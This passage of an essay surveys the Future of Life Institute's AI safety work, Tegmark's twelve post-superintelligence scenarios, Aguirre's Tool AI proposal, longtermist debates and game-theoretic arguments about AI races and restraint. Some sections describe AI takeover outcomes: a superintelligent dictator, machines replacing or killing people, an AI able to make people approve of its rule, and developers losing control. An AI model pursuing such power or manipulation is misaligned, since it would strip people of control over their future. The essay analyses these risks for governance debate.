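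The figures depend on which words count as safety and which as ethics. By the same classification, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had papers in both categories, so the boundary is less rigid than the first percentage suggests. Still, the two fields were more separate than they would be if papers were labelled at random.

The 2015 agenda covered unemployment, privacy and the control of superintelligence in a single document, so it was evidently not meant to create two separate fields. But it had no heading for biased algorithms, which became a central subject of AI ethics, and it mentioned race, class and gender only in relation to the unequal effects of automation. Researchers who cared most about discrimination had little reason to see the agenda as theirs.

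### What would have happened without FLI

Concern about AI was growing before the conference. In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz and Bart Selman, another of the Puerto Rico organisers, led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the main American association of AI researchers. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but they recommended research on how to understand and verify complex systems. Stanford's hundred-year study of AI already listed loss of control as a topic. Burden and colleagues attribute the field's growth after 2014 mainly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the rapid progress of deep learning, which attracted researchers and money. The book and the progress in deep learning would have had much of this effect without the conference.

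The case that FLI made a difference is stronger where its grants can be traced. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 competition as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered the subject "very fringe", and a grant from a competition that prominent AI researchers supported made it easier to work on. FLI may also have influenced Open Philanthropy itself, although the foundation was already investigating the subject. Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks for the foundation, attended the conference in January 2015, and the foundation named AI a priority in March.

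FLI's influence is hardest to establish for the technical advances that mattered most. In 2015 it gave a small grant to Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student. Two years later he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better, a method companies later used to train chatbots to follow instructions. The grant may have helped Christiano, but he did this work with the two companies' staff and computers. The companies also had a commercial reason to pursue it, because customers want a system that does what they ask.

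## Describing futures to choose between, 2017 to 2026

FLI's first grants paid researchers to work out how a machine could do what people want. The grants left open what people should want from such machines, and what kind of society people would like to live in once the machines existed. In 2017 the institute's founders began to describe possible futures that people could choose between.

### Twelve endings

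Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* came out in August 2017. Its title refers to three stages of life. Bacteria inherit both their bodies and their behaviour, people can learn new behaviour but cannot redesign their bodies, and a third kind of life could redesign both. One chapter describes twelve situations that might follow if superintelligence arrives or if something prevents it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve, which differ widely.

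| Scenario | Who is in control | How people live |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | A superintelligence that enforces strict rules | Under its rule, which most of them consider a good thing |
| Enslaved god | The people who keep a superintelligence confined | With unimaginable wealth and technology, which the controllers can use for good or ill |
| Gatekeeper | Mostly people, but a superintelligence stops them from creating another | With robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and no further technological progress beyond a certain point |
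| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Under constant watch, with some kinds of AI research banned |

In the benevolent dictator scenario, people may live very well but decide almost nothing important. In the enslaved god scenario, humans are in charge, but that could mean eight people in a basement, so anyone who says that humans should stay in control still has to say which humans. The other eight scenarios range from a libertarian world, where property rights keep the peace between people and machines, to one in which AI gets rid of everyone by a method they do not understand.

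Tegmark also asked readers what they would prefer, through an online questionnaire that accompanied the book. He published the first 14,866 responses in *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017). Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, what a civilisation should strive for, and which of the twelve scenarios they liked best.

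The respondents chose to take part, presumably because they had heard of the book or the institute and found the subject interesting, so the survey records only what some interested readers liked. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but adding more volunteers would not correct for self-selection. Visitors may also have been influenced by earlier answers, which they could see on the page that invited them to take part, and by the scenarios' names, since a name like "1984" probably put people off. To learn about the wider public, FLI later polled 2,000 American adults for *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

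Tegmark explained why he described possible futures in a 2022 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. When students ask him for career advice, he asks what future excites them. He said that a student who can only answer that she might get cancer or be hit by a bus has a terrible strategy for planning a career, and he thought societies were making the same mistake by imagining almost nothing but dystopias. He did not want to leave the choice of a future to "tech nerds, like me", because knowing how to train a neural network does not qualify anyone to decide what makes people happy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had noticed that this part of the book divided readers more than any other, since some loved it and others called it idle speculation.

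Choosing a society's future is only partly like choosing a career. The members of a society would first have to agree with one another, whereas a student chooses mainly for herself. A student can also usually change her mind later, but several of Tegmark's scenarios leave nobody able to change course.

### A contest to imagine 2045

In 2022 FLI put the question to the public and offered up to $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to practise worldbuilding, working out a coherent imaginary world as novelists and screenwriters do before setting a story in one. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* requires that the world not be dystopian and sets it in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years. AGI must therefore have arrived by 2040, five years earlier than the median guess at the Puerto Rico conference. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an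 uneasy balance of power, and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

Each team wrote two short accounts of a day in somebody's life, answered a set of questions, and made a piece of art, music or video. It also had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year. The timeline was probably the most useful requirement, because to fill in the years in between, teams had to decide who gave up what, and when, to make a pleasant 2045 possible.

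The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Mako Yass of Auckland won with "To Light", a world that, according to the institute, includes an AI-designed pill that greatly extends life and eliminates most human diseases. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a joint team of seven academics from CSER and the Leverhulme Centre won second prize. They imagined "Core Central", in which a single central AGI system governs the world and eventually takes it beyond nation states. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100k worldbuilding* describes other finalists' worlds, including a Kenyan team's, in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions, and another that combines government by citizens chosen by lot with AI that lets people talk to animals.

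These worlds differ on who should govern, as one would hope in a contest meant to supply options. But the rules let every entrant assume much of the success that a real society would have to achieve. One entrant acknowledged this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the contest. He called it "extremely contrived" that AGI could develop as fast as it did in his story and still be handled carefully enough for people to have more than a tiny chance of survival. His best guess was that people would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. FLI told listeners that the ideas on the podcast were not its own positions.

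### From stories to institutions

FLI returned to the subject in January 2024 with a Futures programme. FLI says the programme began with two projects, the Windfall Trust and a set of grants for "Realising Aspirational Futures". FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) lists the trust among efforts to develop institutions for fairly distributing the vast capital that advanced AI may produce. If machines did most paid work, the income that now goes to workers would go to the machines' owners, and many people would need some other claim on it.

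Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a related idea in 2020, the windfall clause, under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. A company gives up little by promising this while nobody knows which company, if any, will make such a profit, but once one has made it, its shareholders have strong reason to resist sharing it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that here ignorance makes early agreement easier. The promise might still not hold, since a company rich enough to trigger it might also be powerful enough to ignore it.

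The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also sought views from outside technology. Its *Policy and Research* describes an initiative called "Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures". The initiative starts from the observation that most people in the world take part in a traditional religion, but strategic discussions of AI largely leave out religious views. FLI helps religious groups voice their hopes and concerns about AI, and works with them to resist its harms and gain its benefits. In September 2026 it published an evangelical writer's essay on how AI might become a tool that fits a Protestant understanding of work.

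Religious groups could bring different views to the discussion as well as more people. Much writing about good futures assumes that people want far longer lives and far less work, and members of some traditions would question one or both. However, FLI is not a neutral host, because it promotes its own policies and can choose its partners.

The Foresight Institute also promotes hopeful futures through a project called Existential Hope, which offers podcasts, events and reading for people who want humanity to flourish as well as survive. The project says in *What if the future could actually be good?* that great outcomes are possible but not guaranteed. It invites readers to consider what they might study or work on, and mostly leaves its guests to describe the future.

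### Aguirre's line between tools and replacements

The most definite option to come out of FLI is the work of one of its founders. Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's executive director, published a long essay in March 2025 that says what to build and what to leave alone. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, began by taking the term AGI apart. "Human-level AI" is too vague for him, because it does not say which humans or which abilities. He preferred to look for three properties:

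- autonomy, or how independently a system acts
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle and adapt to
- intelligence, or how competent it is at those tasks

He calls a system AGI when it has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks this combination makes people so effective, and that a machine with it could therefore replace them altogether instead of helping them with parts of their work. He would not build such a system now, let alone a superintelligence.

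Systems that lack at least one of the properties can be what Aguirre calls Tool AI. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A program that predicts protein shapes may do so better than any chemist but can do nothing else. A chatbot can be general and clever and still be a tool if it waits for instructions. Most AI systems of the time, he said in an interview for TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, "sit there until you ask them to do something". The more common definition of AGI does not mention autonomy, so a machine could meet that definition and still count as a tool under Aguirre's.

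He argues in a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI, including better medicine, faster science and improved education, and that people can probably manage them. Tools would still disrupt society, but he thinks governments already know how to handle the kinds of risk that tools pose. He also argues that many dangers of AGI would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A perfectly obedient AGI could still put a handful of companies in control of the economy, or frighten a rival state into war.

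The boundary is clear in theory but harder to apply to an actual product, because all three properties come in degrees and no one has an agreed way to measure autonomy. A system can also stop being a tool without being retrained. A chatbot becomes much more autonomous, for example, if a programmer connects it to a web browser and a bank account and has it choose its own next steps until it reaches a goal. Aguirre allows tools to be combined if people oversee the whole, but the test then depends on how people use a system as well as on how they built it.

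Commercial pressure works against the boundary too. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tool AIs tend to turn into agents, because a system that waits for human approval at every step is slower and less useful than one that acts. Aguirre knew this, and noted that the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy. He therefore did not rely on them to respect the boundary, and wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train and run AI, impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties, and shield the makers of more limited systems from that liability. Inspectors can measure computing power, though it is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

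Aguirre does not rule out AGI forever. According to the website for *Keep the Future Human*, nobody should build these systems until people can guarantee that they are secure, a condition similar to the one in FLI's call for a moratorium on superintelligence. He accepts that people may eventually want more independent machines, but thinks that decision should come from "humanity as a whole". He describes an option, the first condition for a deliberate choice, far more fully than the contest did, but develops the question of who decides much less.

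### Survive first, or aim higher

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argued instead that humanity should reach what he calls existential security, where the total existential risk is low and stays low, before choosing a destination. He put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. Once safe, people could begin a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and they should try to achieve it only after that. Philosophers would contribute to the reflection, but Ord meant it to be open to everyone, and most people would go on with their ordinary lives while it continued.

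This plan is attractive because nobody alive today has to pick from a list of twelve. It requires humanity to avoid permanent tyranny as well as extinction. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that, to keep the question open while people think, somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking steps such as settling other planets or redesigning their children. A world government strong enough to do this for centuries might become the permanent tyranny that Ord wants to avoid. Ord could reply that only irreversible steps need to wait. That would mean fewer prohibitions, but someone would still have to enforce them.

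William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, doubts that safety would be enough. He and Hilary Greaves had already raised the issue in a 2017 research agenda, which David Althaus quotes in *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause* prioritisation. They asked whether making a future civilisation good might matter more than making sure that there is one. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025), some of them written with Fin Moorhouse, argue that it may. In simplified form:

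expected value of the future = S × F

Here S is the chance that humanity survives, and F is the average share of the best achievable value that a surviving civilisation would realise. Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 90 per cent and F is 20 per cent. The expected value is then 18 per cent of the best possible. Removing every remaining threat to survival would raise it to 20 per cent, while raising F to 30 per cent and leaving S unchanged would raise it to 27 per cent.

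The argument depends on F being low. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably is, because a civilisation can get most things right and still lose most of the value through one large moral error. A rich and peaceful society might mistreat billions of conscious machines without recognising that they can suffer, much as prosperous societies in the past defended slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also unsure that people would correct such errors after enough reflection. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could let whoever holds power this century lock in their values for a very long time, in which case Ord's reflection might come too late. His proposals include preventing anyone from using AI to seize power, and settling early how to treat digital minds and who may claim resources in space.

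Someone who thinks that a world of free, healthy and reasonably happy people is already close to the best possible will reject the low figure for F and put it much higher, which makes survival matter most. With S at 90 per cent and F at 95, removing the threats to survival adds 9.5 percentage points, while perfecting the surviving world adds only 4.5. Althaus shows that the priority also depends on how people weigh good against bad. A person who expects the future to contain a thousand times as much good as bad, and weighs them equally, has a strong reason to prevent extinction. If she expected only ten times as much good, and thought that preventing bad things was a hundred times as important, she would have more reason to improve the future than to ensure that it happens.

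Aguirre's proposal is compatible with both positions. Delaying AGI would give Ord's reflection more time, and Aguirre shares MacAskill's fear of concentrated power. He differs from them on what a society has to decide now. His proposal requires agreement on a class of machines to avoid, which is a smaller demand than agreement on what makes a civilisation good.

### Whose imagination, and whose judgement

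A scenario can contain only what its author thought of or was willing to consider. People deliberately stop superintelligence in only two of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, once through a police state and once by returning to a life like that of the Amish. None of the twelve describes a free, technologically modern society that decides not to build superintelligence, which is roughly what his co-founder recommended eight years later. The contest had the same gap, because its rules required AGI to exist. Anyone who took Tegmark's list as complete would have concluded that restraint meant tyranny or poverty, and anyone who relied on the contest in the same way would never have considered restraint at all.

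Detail can also make a future seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, although adding detail can never raise the probability. A complete timeline for the contest covered 23 years and contained at least 46 events. If each event had a 95 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all of them happening would be about 9 per cent. A vivid world is therefore better for finding out what people want than for judging what is likely to happen. This does not discredit the entrants' work, since FLI told them that worldbuilding was not prediction.

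More authors with different starting points would help with omissions, and FLI's approach to religious groups is a step in that direction. Adding authors does less to answer the second objection, that a society may be unable to judge a future that would change its values. The philosopher L. A. Paul illustrated this difficulty in 2014 by asking readers to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already changed all say they love it, but they are now judging as vampires. The person deciding cannot know what the new life would be like, or whether to trust the tastes she would have afterwards.

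In several of Tegmark's scenarios, people approve of the outcome. Most approve of the benevolent dictator, and in "descendants" people feel proud of the machines that replace them. An AI able to run the world could presumably also make people approve, so their approval is weak evidence that the outcome is good. Disapproval from people today isn't decisive either. Many Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled by religious freedom and by women in parliament, but few of their descendants think those objections should have been enough to prevent either change.

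Althaus expected a similar instability on a smaller scale. He proposed asking people how many happy inhabitants a new world would need before they would create it, if 100 others there had to suffer extremely. He thought the answers would vary with the wording and drift over weeks or years. He conceded that many people would make up their numbers, but he thought this was often better than making the whole decision arbitrarily.

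He also suggested that people probably agree more about terrible futures than about excellent ones. If he is right, scenarios are more reliable for ruling out futures than for choosing one to aim for. A Catholic, a libertarian and a utilitarian may never agree on the best of the twelve, but all three can reject the one in which machines kill everyone. They would find it harder to agree about the gatekeeper scenario, which keeps people safe and mostly free but permanently rules out some of what their descendants might have wanted.

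## Whether a society can decide what gets built

Describing possible futures is useful only if people can influence which one they get. Technological determinism is the view that they can't, because technology develops along its own course. In 2025 Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, defended a strong version of this view in an essay called "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) summarizes the essay's advice as joining what you can't beat. Mechanize was considering whether to build modest tools or AI agents that automate whole jobs, and it decided that the outcome would be the same either way. Aguirre wanted governments to make a similar choice. Mechanize stands to profit from its conclusion, but people with no commercial interest in determinism have also defended it.

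### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom conjectured that unless research and development more or less stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He called this the technological completion conjecture.

A capability is something people can do, and a technology is one way of doing it, so a society that rejects one technology may still get the same capability through another. Bostrom accepted that funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, but he thought that general progress would eventually make even a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. DNA sequencing shows how much easier a task can become. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, and a single laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day.

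The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* paraphrases Bostrom's conjecture as covering every capability that the laws of physics allow, but Bostrom limited it to important basic capabilities. He also described two ways it could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent and successful ban would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore cannot be used to show that such a ban must fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that the ban will fail.

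The conjecture also includes no dates. It would still hold if people built a machine 300 years later than they could have. No evidence available today could refute it, since a technology that nobody has built may always come later. The difference between five years and fifty matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do about AI in this century. Bostrom added that having a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on laws, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. His version of determinism leaves a society with much more to decide than Mechanize's does.

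### What competition does to choice

Bostrom's conjecture is about where technology ends up and does not explain what would push societies there against their wishes. Allan Dafoe, who later set up the governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an explanation in his article *On Technological Determinism* (2015). In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, described the academic dispute behind the article. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner had described technology almost as an independent force. A later generation of historians and sociologists, known as constructivists, studied how particular machines came about. They found people with competing ideas, many dead ends, and no guarantee that the bicycle would look as it does. When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, his department told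 him that determinism was a straw man.

Dafoe thought each side was right at its own scale. Researchers who study a few inventors in detail tend to find choice, while those who compare centuries tend to find a pattern that no one chose. He compared the second group to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead but cannot say how the Moon would move water. Other scientists have shown that wind and falling rocks make waves, and they dismiss this person. The observation is correct, but it needs a mechanism.

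Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. Other scholars had said that technology only opens a door, and he replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, many societies can ignore a new technology until one of them adopts it and gains an advantage in war or trade. The others then have to adopt it too or lose land, customers and people to that society. Eventually the technology is everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

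A society therefore has the most choice where competition is weakest. Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They brought the gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns, and for some 200 years Japan kept a social order with the samurai at the top. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and said he would come back for an answer with more ships. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Japan had this much time because it was surrounded by sea, and that a country on the open plains of Asia would have had far less.

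Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan lost the technology of firearms. Villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals. Japan's military technology did fall behind, which fits his argument well enough, because Japan had no military rival to worry about until Perry came.

Wiblin also objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of a French invasion surely does not shape its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but replied that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still push a government to reform. He also cited an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain at first relied on local power stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, and moved towards a national grid once the local system had become too expensive. Dafoe added that war often makes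 such costs urgent.

Earlier in the interview, Dafoe said that people also anticipate pressure before they feel it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a government adopts a technology when nobody is threatening it, a determinist can say that the government foresaw a threat, while a constructivist can say that it believed in national greatness. Dafoe concedes that this is a problem of method.

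If competition limits choice, less competition should widen it. In a shorter 2009 essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom observed that when one country stopped growing, others overtook it and could then invade it or force it to reform. A world with a single highest authority, which he calls a singleton, would have no outside competitor to do this. It could end arms races, but it might also be impossible to overthrow. Kulveit, who ran FHI's pandemic forecasting project, makes a milder point against Mechanize. He admits that humanity does not act together very well at present, but says complete determinism ignores the possibility that this could change.

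Voters who believe a technology is inevitable also have little reason to discuss whether they want it. Dotson (2015) says determinism's antidemocratic slant is well recognised among scholars, and studies how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. Collingridge describes a similar effect among electricity planners, whose forecasts came true because they built for them. Dafoe worries about the opposite error, which leads reformers to direct their efforts where the system will resist just as strongly.

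### Two developers and a penalty

Tegmark took his explanation for why people mismanage technology from Tallinn, and it is a small-scale version of Dafoe's. Tegmark wrote that incentives had driven people to a "bad Nash equilibrium", and he blamed the same cause for overfishing and deforestation. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The equilibrium is bad if everybody would prefer another outcome that nobody can reach alone.

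Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either wait until a powerful technology is safe or race to build it now. The numbers are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to each developer.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A developer does best when it races alone, because it takes the whole market or the military lead. If its rival also races, neither gets far ahead and both end up with a more dangerous product. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a paper FLI helped to fund, explains that the danger grows because developers in a race invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid methods of control that would make their systems slower or weaker.

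If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. A promise does not help, because even if A trusts B to wait, A still does better by racing.

Now suppose that somebody reliably imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races.

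| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B waits, A now gets 3 by waiting and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by waiting and −1 by racing. Waiting is now better by 1 in both cases, so both developers wait and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect.

A penalty only deters developers who expect to be caught. If the enforcer detects a racer half the time, a penalty of 2 costs the racer 1 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from racing. The chance of detection therefore has to be above 50 per cent. A penalty of 10 would need a chance of only a little over 10 per cent. False accusations weaken the deterrent as well, since a developer that may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. Let d be the chance of catching a developer that races, f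 the chance of wrongly punishing one that waits, and P the penalty. Waiting is better if

(d − f) × P > 1

With a penalty of 2, an inspectorate that catches 60 per cent of racers but also punishes 15 per cent of the innocent fails, because racing raises the expected penalty by only 0.9.

Detection also has to come early, because a fine means little to a company that already controls a superintelligence, and perhaps no court could collect it. Bostrom and his co-authors mention monitoring that could detect and stop a destructive use of a technology in time, or else central control over the technology itself. Some technologies are easier to detect early than others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that the construction of a nuclear power station in the United States becomes obvious fairly early, whereas a data centre training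 an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

One way the developers might do without an enforcer is to expect to meet again. If A races today, it gains 1, but B can respond by racing in every later round, and A then loses 2 in each of them. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice as long as both think that after every round there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. That condition is easier to satisfy for fishing fleets, which meet every season, than for AI developers, whose race to superintelligence might end after one round.

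The other is to doubt that winning the race is worth as much as it seems. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that AI differs from an ordinary arms race, which one side can win, because the winner may be the AI. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would lose control of its system and get 0, racing alone is worth 2 on average instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets if both wait. A would still rather race than be left behind, so it should wait only if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait too. Reassuring each developer that the other will wait then matters more than punishing those that race.

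But each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. One that trusts its engineers will still see a prize of 4, and a single such developer is enough for the technology to get built. Evidence that changed its mind would deter it as well as a penalty would, which is another argument for the research that FLI funded. Developers sometimes stop voluntarily, as AI companies did for short periods in 2026, but a short stop gives up little of the lead that makes racing attractive.

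### Cases in which people held back

The game predicts that nobody will give up a large advantage without a penalty or some equivalent. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, looked for exceptions. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned promising technologies surprisingly often. He counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed a good deal of analysis.

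Some cases in which people held back from a technology are very odd. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network that might have become something like the internet. States have considered or begun between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

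Maas thinks that people underestimate restraint because it leaves little evidence. They remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop better than the weapons that nobody built. When people do learn of an unbuilt weapon, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas accepts that this is sometimes why a weapon went unbuilt, but in other cases he finds that the reason was bureaucratic disputes, treaty commitments or concern about the risks.

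Maas is probably right that the record is incomplete, but a long list is not yet evidence that people can resist temptation. The sawmill case involved a misunderstanding. Maas also says that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Heavy batteries with a short range are a simpler explanation, and Dafoe suspects that such accounts of abandoned alternatives are often overstated. Even the abandoned nuclear programmes are hard to interpret. South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them. They faced a penalty for continuing, and they needed the weapon less than they would have without American protection.

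AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It counts a technology only if someone could have expected substantial value from it but held back because of harms that would have fallen mainly on other people. Jeffrey Heninger studied three candidates for the project. Korzekwa drew lessons from them and warned that his write-up sounds more confident than he is.

The first candidate is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, so even the lowest benefit would be a hundred times the highest cost. Nobody has done it on any serious scale. Those who would gain most say there is too little research to know whether it is safe. Research is scarce partly because climate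 scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments. In such a small field, a few respected people can do a lot to discourage research, as the biologists who organised the moratorium on recombinant DNA did, or to encourage it. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on solar geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

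Probably no one gave up a large advantage here. A cooler planet would benefit nearly everybody, so the country that paid for it would keep only a small share of the gain. The method would also work within months or years, and the worst harm from warming is still to come, so a government that holds back today can change its mind later and lose fairly little.

Nuclear power is a better example. Several countries have blocked or discouraged it. In some cases this has cost tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, mostly because the countries burned coal instead. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011. In the United States, according to Korzekwa, safety rules made power stations ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity had lowered the cost of the next station. Then regulation and public opposition cut the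 number of new stations. With fewer chances to learn, engineers developed the technology more slowly and costs rose, which made nuclear power still less attractive.

Here people did forgo something large for decades. But the loss was spread thinly over everyone who breathed the smoke, and no company or ministry could have collected most of the gain. Nor did any rival become strong enough through cheap electricity to force the others to follow. Meanwhile, the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons, where it did have a rival. We would expect this contrast from Dafoe's mechanism. Restraint can also be a mistake. Korzekwa thinks the public is badly wrong to support the present safety rules, and if the estimates of deaths from coal are even roughly right, it is hard to disagree with him.

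The third candidate is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first for Covid-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Researchers rarely run challenge trials, and Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Research ethics boards are reluctant to allow them.

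The public lost a great deal by waiting, but the manufacturers may not have. Demand for vaccines was not going to disappear in a month, and a company that infected people without permission might not have survived the scandal. The reviewers had little to gain from saying yes because, as Korzekwa notes, regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong and hardly any credit when it goes well. This makes them slow but also hard to tempt, which is useful for whoever has to impose the penalty in the racing game.

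The history of biological weapons shows that a ban can fail when nobody can detect cheating. The United States gave up little when President Nixon renounced these weapons in 1969, because it already had nuclear weapons and its planners doubted that germs would be much use in battle. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Korzekwa cites Soviet research on these weapons as the best example he knows of a government doing what nearly everyone condemns because it expected to get away with it.

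Nuclear power is the clearest case of a large sacrifice, but the people who made the decision would not have received the gains. Korzekwa regards the uncertainty over who could have captured the value as the main reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. He also notes that two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a policy with the same rate of success would not be enough.

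Maas reaches a similar view of AI despite his longer list. Projects were easier to abandon when they took many years, earned no money along the way and belonged to one institution, or when the public disliked them. These features are weak or missing in AI, which companies can sell at every stage. He concludes that history provides no reliable method for restraint, though he does not consider restraint hopeless.

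### Choosing the order

A society that cannot stop a technology from arriving may still be able to influence what arrives first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection is ready in time. The idea is compatible with his completion conjecture, since two societies could end up with the same capabilities and still fare very differently if only one of them had the vaccine before the virus.

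In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, including Dafoe and Sandberg, developed the idea into advice for governments and funders. They distinguished three kinds of helpful technology, which Dafoe illustrates in his interview. A safety technology makes a dangerous technology less harmful, as a seat belt does for a car. A defensive technology protects people from the danger, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit more safely, as solar power might have done if it had become cheaper than coal much earlier.

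Tegmark used the seat belt to show how people learn from their mistakes. Dafoe uses it to show that they need not have waited, because a strap can be made without an engine and could have been ready before the first car was sold. But people also have to use a protective technology, so having it early would not have been enough. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and Britain did not make drivers wear one until 1983.

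This approach is attractive largely because half of it requires nobody's consent. A foundation that wants a vaccine can pay for one whatever its rivals are doing, so it doesn't face the enforcement problem that a ban would. Drago argues, against Mechanize, that people can achieve this. Dafoe calls the idea very important and says the whole field of AGI safety rests on it, but he has doubts about how often it can work. To deliberately change the order in which technologies arrive, someone has to find two that are both nearly within reach and that nobody else is already pursuing. Anyone who could do that reliably could make a fortune in business. They must also foresee where each path leads, including the later inventions it makes possible.

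There may also be limits to how much anyone can change when a technology is discovered. Dafoe notes that some of the basic ideas behind neural networks appeared long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could have stumbled on them. Within that period, a funder might hasten or delay such a discovery by a few years, but probably not by decades.

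The hardest problem is that many advances both make AI safer and speed up its development. Training an AI system on people's judgements, the method Christiano and his colleagues demonstrated in 2017, makes it more likely to do what its users want. This improves safety, but it also turned language models into products that millions of people would pay for, which brought more money and competition into AI. A better understanding of how neural networks work could help engineers find dangerous goals in a system or build a more powerful one.

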